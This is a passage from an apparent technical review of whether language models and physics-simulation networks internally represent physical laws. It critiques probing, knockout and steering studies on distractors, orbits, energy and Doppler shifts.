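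The rate also depended on the kind of detail. Qwen was sensitive on 34% of the families with an irrelevant variable, such as a temperature, and on 53% of those with a distractor in the same units as the answer. In the main test, it was also sensitive on all five families where the prompt restates the relevant quantity in equivalent units, such as 0.2 kW instead of 200 W. This is another reason to check that a model understands a unit conversion before using that conversion to test a law.

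The most extreme cases involve distractors that nearly equal the answer. One problem asks for the torque of a 20-newton force on a 0.4-metre lever at 60 degrees, which is 6.928 newton-metres. The prompt also mentions a separate wrench with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14. With 6.9, the log-probability of the correct answer was 10.03 lower than with 3.5. But across 100 families with such distractors, closeness to the answer correlated with S at only 0.074, so the effect is confined to a few near matches.

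"Confidence" is also too strong a word for what changed in the torque problem. The log-probability of the correct answer fell from −45.5 to −55.6, which is a fall in probability from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁴. Qwen was very unlikely to give that answer in either case, and it was wrong on all four prompts. When the distractor was 6.9, it answered 6.84, which is much closer to the correct answer than the 13.86 it gave when the distractor was 3.5. A fall in the probability of one exact string can therefore be a poor guide to whether the physics got worse.

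Copying doesn't fully explain the near matches either. In another problem, the probability of the correct answer, a force of 18 newtons, fell most when an irrelevant wall temperature was 18 °C. Copying the number from the prompt should have made "18" more likely. Qwen again answered incorrectly every time, so the result shows that a matching numeral affected the probabilities but doesn't show how.

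The probe on layer 18 scored 0.760 at predicting sensitive families. A classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, scored 0.727, which is closer to the probe's score than the text classifier discussed earlier came. The 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier runs from −0.074 to 0.141, which includes zero. A probe fitted to predict whether the model would answer correctly scored 0.766 when used to predict sensitive families. The hidden states may therefore indicate little more than that a problem is difficult for the model or that the model is uncertain about it.

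It is also unclear whether the signal transfers to new areas of physics. Holding out whole domains, such as thermodynamics, gave a score of 0.750, but the same procedure averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels. A frozen probe scored 0.820 on 15 new families, but only 0.667 on the five with distractors in matching units and 0.688 on the ten with equivalent units. The probe's outputs were higher overall for the second group, and a larger share of that group was sensitive, so the pooled score partly reflects the difference between the groups. A probe for law orientation could score higher for the same reason if most of the diffusion laws in a test were direct and most of the grain-size laws were inverse.

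### Shared heads and separate probes

To find what carries the distractor's influence, *Confidence Without Cause* knocks out four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families with unit-matched distractors. It measures the effect as recovery, the reduction in S divided by the original S, so a recovery of 1 means the fall in probability has disappeared. Recovery averaged 1.870, compared with 0.021 for random disturbances of the same size, and the model's accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. Head 11 accounted for almost all of the effect.

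This is good evidence that the head matters for the behaviour, but removing it did not make the model behave like an ideal solver. If S starts at 2, a recovery of 1.87 changes it to 2 − 1.87 × 2 = −1.74, so the correct answer becomes *more* likely in every prompt with a changed distractor than in the first prompt. Capping each recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.969, which does not show this overshoot. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

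The heads were selected on unit-matched distractors, but knocking them out also worked on all five families tested with an irrelevant variable. It failed on most families with equivalent units. Probes did not transfer between irrelevant variables and unit-matched distractors, even though the knockout worked on both. A probe for sensitivity to irrelevant variables scored 0.451 on unit-matched distractors, and a probe for sensitivity to unit-matched distractors scored 0.511 on irrelevant variables, both close to chance. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.018.

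For example, suppose a head copies a number from the distractor sentence to the last token, adding a vector along one direction if the number is a temperature and along another if it is a torque. Removing the head would prevent both disturbances, but a probe fitted to the temperature direction couldn't read the torque direction.

The probes could also have failed because of too little data. Two unrelated directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude, almost exactly the reported value. Only 35 families had an irrelevant variable, and 12 of those were sensitive, so the fitted direction may be mostly noise. The paper lists a score of 0.728 for a probe fitted and tested on unit-matched distractors, but no equivalent score for irrelevant variables. The split-half comparison described earlier would help settle whether the model encodes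 the two kinds of detail differently.

For laws, the finding is mainly a reason to be careful when interpreting a failed transfer test. A probe trained on diffusion questions might fail on grain-size questions even if the model uses the same attention head in both to combine the law with the stated change. A researcher could look for such a head by finding the heads that matter for diffusion questions and disabling them on grain-size questions. But a shared head would not establish a shared law, because it might move any number or direction word regardless of the physics. DECOY's results are not evidence against a common code for whether a law is direct or inverse, because its labels record only whether a model is easily disturbed.

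Distractors could still be useful additions to the directional prompts. A prompt might state that a metal's grain diameter rises from 10 to 40 micrometres while the humidity in the next room falls from 40% to 10%, and ask about yield strength. In the matched prompt, the humidity would rise instead, and the grain diameter would change by the same amount in the same direction. If a readout of the physical outcome differed between the two prompts, it would depend on a comparison of numbers that has nothing to do with the metal.

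## Laws inside models that predict physical systems

A materials prompt describes the physics in words, so word association could always explain a right answer. Networks trained on simulated orbits or fluids avoid this problem because their training data contain only numbers, generated from equations the researcher knows exactly. But these networks are not trained on text, so finding a law inside one would show that learning to predict can produce a law-like representation, not that language models have one.

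Most of the networks in this section are of that kind. The exceptions are three chatbots in a small side experiment on orbits and the language models in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which were asked to continue a series of positions.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

Song and colleagues simulated three masses joined in a line by two springs and gave a language model the masses' positions at each time step as text. For each of the next 32 steps, they supplied the correct positions of the first two masses and had the model predict the position of the third. The forecasts of their main model, Qwen3-14B, improved as the history in the prompt grew from 32 to 512 steps.

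Just before each forecast, Song and colleagues recorded the hidden state, which in this model contains 5,120 numbers, and measured how strongly each number correlated with physical quantities such as kinetic, potential and total energy. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. These correlations were weak in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones, and grew with the length of the history. The paper shows them as graphs without listing values. Systems of two and four masses had a similar peak, although it was substantially lower for four. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the peak rose with size. In Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, the pattern across layers was quite different, so the peak in the middle may be particular to Qwen3.

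The result for total energy is weaker than it looks. Energy stays constant along each trajectory, so the 20 successful trajectories in the analysis gave only 20 different energies to match. If 5,120 unrelated numbers each stayed constant within a trajectory, the best of them would correlate with energy at more than 0.7 by chance. Song and colleagues compared energy with random values of the same size and found no substantial correlations for the random values. But if they drew a new random value at every time step, the best chance correlation would be only about 0.15, which would make the test too easy to pass. Shuffling the energies between trajectories would be a fairer control.

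The prompt also doesn't give enough information to calculate the energy, because it omits the masses and spring stiffnesses. Doubling all of them doubles the energy without changing the motion. The model can therefore have tracked only something that correlates with energy, such as how far and how fast the masses swing.

To see whether the forecasts depended on these features, Song and colleagues multiplied each number in the hidden state by how quickly the probability of the forecast digits changed with it. In the middle layers, numbers that correlated more strongly with energy-related quantities tended to matter more when the forecast succeeded. This relationship mostly disappeared when the forecast failed, and it was absent for the third mass's position. However, in most failed forecasts the model settled on a nearly constant value, which makes them a weak comparison. The method also estimates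 only the effect of a small change, and they did not use steering or patching in the experiment.

Even a perfect reading of energy would not demonstrate a law that transfers, because energy is a quantity and a law describes how one quantity responds to another. The search for correlated features was also run separately in each system, so a peak at a similar depth doesn't mean the same features were responsible. A stronger test would select a feature using springs, freeze it, and check whether it still tracked energy in a swinging pendulum.

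### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It predicted the next position very accurately, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

Kepler could also predict orbits well, by fitting ellipses to them, without knowing the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues therefore asked what the network would do with a new task. If it organised orbits by the quantities in Newton's mechanics, it should find it easy to learn other functions of those quantities from a few examples. Their test, the inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

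1. Choose the state that the network ought to have learned. Here it consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output is a different linear function of that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and measure how close its predictions are for each pair of inputs.
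5. Compare these distances with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

Whichever function a copy of the network learned, it should make nearly the same prediction for two inputs with nearly the same state. Instead, the network often made different predictions for orbits with very similar states and similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. With r for the distance and m₁ and m₂ for the masses, they got a different formula from each of five samples:

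| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

These formulas fail even to show which way the force changes with mass and distance. Gravity gets stronger as either mass increases and weaker as distance increases. Apart from its oscillating bracket, the first formula wrongly has the force grow with distance and shrink as m₂ increases. Three of the others leave out distance. The same procedure recovered the true law from all five samples when it used an oracle's predictions, so neither the data nor the search can fully explain the failure.

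Vafa and colleagues' results are evidence that the network does not use Newton's law, but they do not support their conclusion that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were random selections of 1,000 points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The search for a formula probably gave different results across samples because no simple formula fitted the predictions well.

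Another experiment used only pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). Vafa and colleagues call this formula nonsensical too, and it is nonsensical as a law of gravity. It omits the second mass, but it correctly has the force rising with m₁ and falling with r. A network can evidently fail a test for a formula and still have learned whether some of the variables raise or lower the outcome.

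The three chatbots were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 and several generations old. Each received the coordinates of a planet over 450 time steps, along with ten values of the force, which the prompt did not identify as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The task is simple for anyone who guesses the law, because the masses don't change within a solar system, so the force depends only on distance. In one prompt, the value is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun. At the final step the distance is 25.6, so the answer is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)², or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The models could surely state Newton's law, but they often failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers, although recognising that the law was relevant may have been the harder part.

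### Whether the test changed the network

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the test itself might cause poor force predictions by damaging the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and propose PhyIP, a protocol that leaves the network frozen. They fit a linear probe to the hidden states, using the same probe weights at every time step, and test it on simulations with parameters outside the range used in training. They then use symbolic regression to turn the probe's output into a formula.

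They first applied PhyIP to networks that predict the next state of a simulated gas, and tried to read the gas's total internal energy E. In the table, P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the speed towards or away from the star's centre. Each error is the average percentage error for the best network in that simulation.

| Simulation | Unseen conditions | Frozen probe | Full fine-tuning | Formula from the frozen probe |
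|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent gas layer | 9 cooling rates | 36.9% | 41.2% | E ≈ 1.48P |
| Red supergiant | 3 stages of evolution | 18.2% | 21.1% | E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv² |
| Supernova | 27 environments | 140.4% | 18.3% | Nothing physical |

The supernova results are the best argument for freezing the network during testing. No network predicted the explosion well, and the frozen probe's output barely correlated with the energy. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3%, presumably by teaching the network something it had not learned in training. Adapting a network during a test can therefore make it seem to have had knowledge that it lacked, and it can also hide knowledge that the network already had.

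The two formulas are less impressive. In the gas layer, the researchers define the energy as 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the whole region, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. A network has to keep track of the pressure to predict its next value, so the formula mostly shows that a probe can find a quantity the network was given. A linear probe on the raw inputs did worse, with an error of 58.5%, but it needed a separate weight for every point in space, while PhyIP's probe used the same weights everywhere. If the probe on the raw inputs had also used shared weights, it could have computed the current energy exactly by multiplying the pressure by 1.5.

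For the red supergiant, Internò and colleagues interpret the extra term as a correction for the kinetic energy of the moving gas, and point out that its units are right. But internal energy excludes the gas's overall motion, so it is unclear why the formula should need this correction. Their search also heavily penalised formulas with inconsistent units, so the correct units add little further support for their interpretation.

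To address the dispute directly, Internò and colleagues trained a transformer like the one from the earlier study and tried to read the force vector from it in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. With the network frozen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.65 after fine-tuning only the last layer and 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning changed the later layers most and made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from them.

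This is good evidence that the original network contained information about force that fine-tuning can obscure. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers chose the layer for the probe using the same 50 test sets. Correlation can also overstate how well a probe recovers a force vector. On a circular orbit, the force points toward the star, so its components are the planet's coordinates multiplied by a negative constant. A probe that read only the coordinates could therefore correlate perfectly with the force without using any law relating force to distance. A probe on the raw inputs scored 0.45, so coordinates alone don't explain the result, but they may have helped. For Uranus, the frozen probe's correlation was about 0.8 while its error was about 70%, as one would expect if it got the direction right and the strength wrong.

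The recovered formula is also too incomplete to clearly count as Newton's law. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the inverse-square part contained neither mass. A simpler candidate from the same probe, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases with distance.

The objection doesn't fully explain the five strange formulas either. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is true of the experiment on our solar system's planets, but the five formulas came from a network fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses.

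Another possible cause is the way the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, note that the original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised vector. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other. In the released model, a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network would struggle to work out distances, let alone forces. But this readout used only the vectors that enter the first layer. The frozen probe's success suggests that later layers may have corrected some of the error.

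Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a long history of positions can fit a curve to the orbit and extend it, but one given only the latest positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Networks given long histories reportedly fitted ellipses, while those given short histories represented the force. Both methods can predict an orbit well, so accurate predictions don't show which one a network uses. The central mass was the same in every simulated orbit, so a network could have learned how force depends on distance without learning that force also depends on mass.

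### Moving a concept between simulations

PhyIP fits a new probe for each kind of simulation, so its success doesn't show that two kinds are encoded in the same way. Fear and colleagues tested sharing more directly in Walrus, a large model for predicting physical simulations. They subtracted its activations in one regime from those in a contrasting one, for example with and without vortices, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model ran. They found directions for vorticity (local rotation), diffusion and the passage of time. Adding or subtracting these could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down a simulation.

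They report that directions from one physical system also steered others, which is the closest result here to transfer across mechanisms. In their abstract, they don't name the pairs of systems, give a success rate or explain how they judged success beyond these visible effects. That matters because a picture can look right without obeying the physics, so a direction that merely blurred it might pass for diffusion. When a drop of dye diffuses along a line, the variance of its position grows by 2Dt in time t, where D is the diffusivity, and the total amount of dye stays the same. Steering that doubled D should therefore double the rate at which the variance grows and leave the total unchanged.

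Even if steering passed this test, it would not show that the model represents a law's orientation. Steering along a direction for "more diffusion" changes how much diffusion occurs, whereas the law that diffusivity rises with temperature relates diffusion to another variable.

Liu and Chen (2026) use a stricter measure of success in a smaller experiment, reported in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their network predicts the motion of two colliding objects and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. They changed the hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to represent a different velocity for one object, then let the network run for 12 steps without further changes. The resulting path had to match a simulation that started with the new velocity. The method met a threshold they had set in advance for newly trained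 copies of the network, two copies out of three, though they fitted the subspace separately for each copy. It also worked for changes to both components of an object's velocity, although they had fitted it on changes to one, but changes of position failed the controls.

### Where a representation stops following its law

Liu and Chen limit their claims to a stated range of starting conditions, edit sizes and times. *LAWFUL* (2026) makes such a range part of the test. It studies a transformer that turns motion capture, the recorded positions of markers on a moving body, into the signal a radar would receive. *MoCap2Radar* (2025) describes a network of this kind, which predicts the strength of the radar signal at each frequency from a short window of marker positions.

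The relevant law is the Doppler relation, f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed of a marker towards or away from the radar, λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the shift in frequency. With a wavelength of 5 cm, a speed of 1 m/s gives a shift of 40 Hz and 2 m/s gives 80 Hz. *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026) uses this proportionality as a test. If a researcher multiplies the speed of every marker by some factor, a network that follows the law should multiply every frequency shift by the same factor. This test is stricter than checking whether the shift changes in the right direction, because a network that had learned only that higher speeds give larger shifts would usually get the factor wrong.

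In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora ask whether the network's internal computation uses the law throughout its domain of validity, the range of conditions in which the law holds. They describe four missing tools for answering such questions about continuous quantities:

- a measure of whether interventions have the effects the law predicts, which also accounts for how much of the possible range they cover
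- a test of the domain in which the responsible part of the network, its "circuit", follows the law
- a check that the network respects what the law keeps constant and avoids what it forbids
- a measure of how a derived quantity, such as speed, flows through the circuit

They claim to supply the first two and to lay the groundwork for the others. The abstract doesn't report how well the transformer did.

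A claim that a network follows a general law should state the range of inputs over which the law is meant to hold. Suppose a network follows the Doppler law exactly up to 3 m/s and returns 120 Hz for anything faster. If 95 of 100 test recordings contain only slower movements, the network gets 95% of them right. But if the law should hold up to 10 m/s, the network follows it over only 30% of the range. The 95% mostly reflects which recordings the researcher collected. A scaling test that starts at 2 m/s would also miss the problem if it increased the speed by a fifth, but would reveal it if it doubled the speed.

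Checking the circuit is a stricter test than checking the output. One part of a network might compute the Doppler shift for slow movements while another retrieves typical signals for fast ones. The output could be right at every speed, but the claim that the first part represents the law would hold only for slow movements.

A representation can also extend too far. The Hall–Petch relation says that a material gets stronger as its grains shrink, and a representation would overextend it by applying it to grains so small that the trend has reversed. Prompts that differ only in grain diameter, from a millimetre down to a few nanometres, could reveal both kinds of error.

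### How far each result reaches

These studies differ most in how far their test conditions were from those used for training or fitting. The smallest change is a new trajectory from a familiar system, followed by parameter values outside the training range, and then a different physical system.

| Study | Type of network | What was new | What transferred | What failed or remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
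| Song and colleagues | Language models | New trajectories; two to four masses | A peak in Qwen3's middle layers | No fixed feature tested across systems |
| Vafa and colleagues | Orbit transformer | New solar systems; a new task | Accurate orbits | Newton's law of force |
| Liu and Chen | Collision model | Combined edits; nearby moments | Changes of velocity | Changes of position |
| Internò and colleagues | Orbit and fluid models | Parameters outside the training range | Readouts of force and energy | Supernova; masses in the force law |
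| Chen and colleagues | Radar transformer | Speeds multiplied by a common factor | No score in the abstract | No score in the abstract |
| Fear and colleagues | Fluid and other simulations | Other physical systems | Some steering directions | Success rate and pairs of systems |

The largest step has the least detail available and involved a network that doesn't use language. None of the studies fitted a readout of law orientation on one mechanism, froze it, and applied it to another.

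Springs and orbits would suit such a test well. A mass on a spring takes longer to complete one oscillation if the mass is larger, and less time if the spring is stiffer. A planet takes longer to go round a star if its orbit is larger, and less time if the star is more massive. Each mechanism therefore has a direct law and an inverse law for the same output, the period, but more mass lengthens the period on a spring and shortens it around a star. A probe that had only learned to associate "mass" with "longer" on springs would get the effect of the star's mass wrong.
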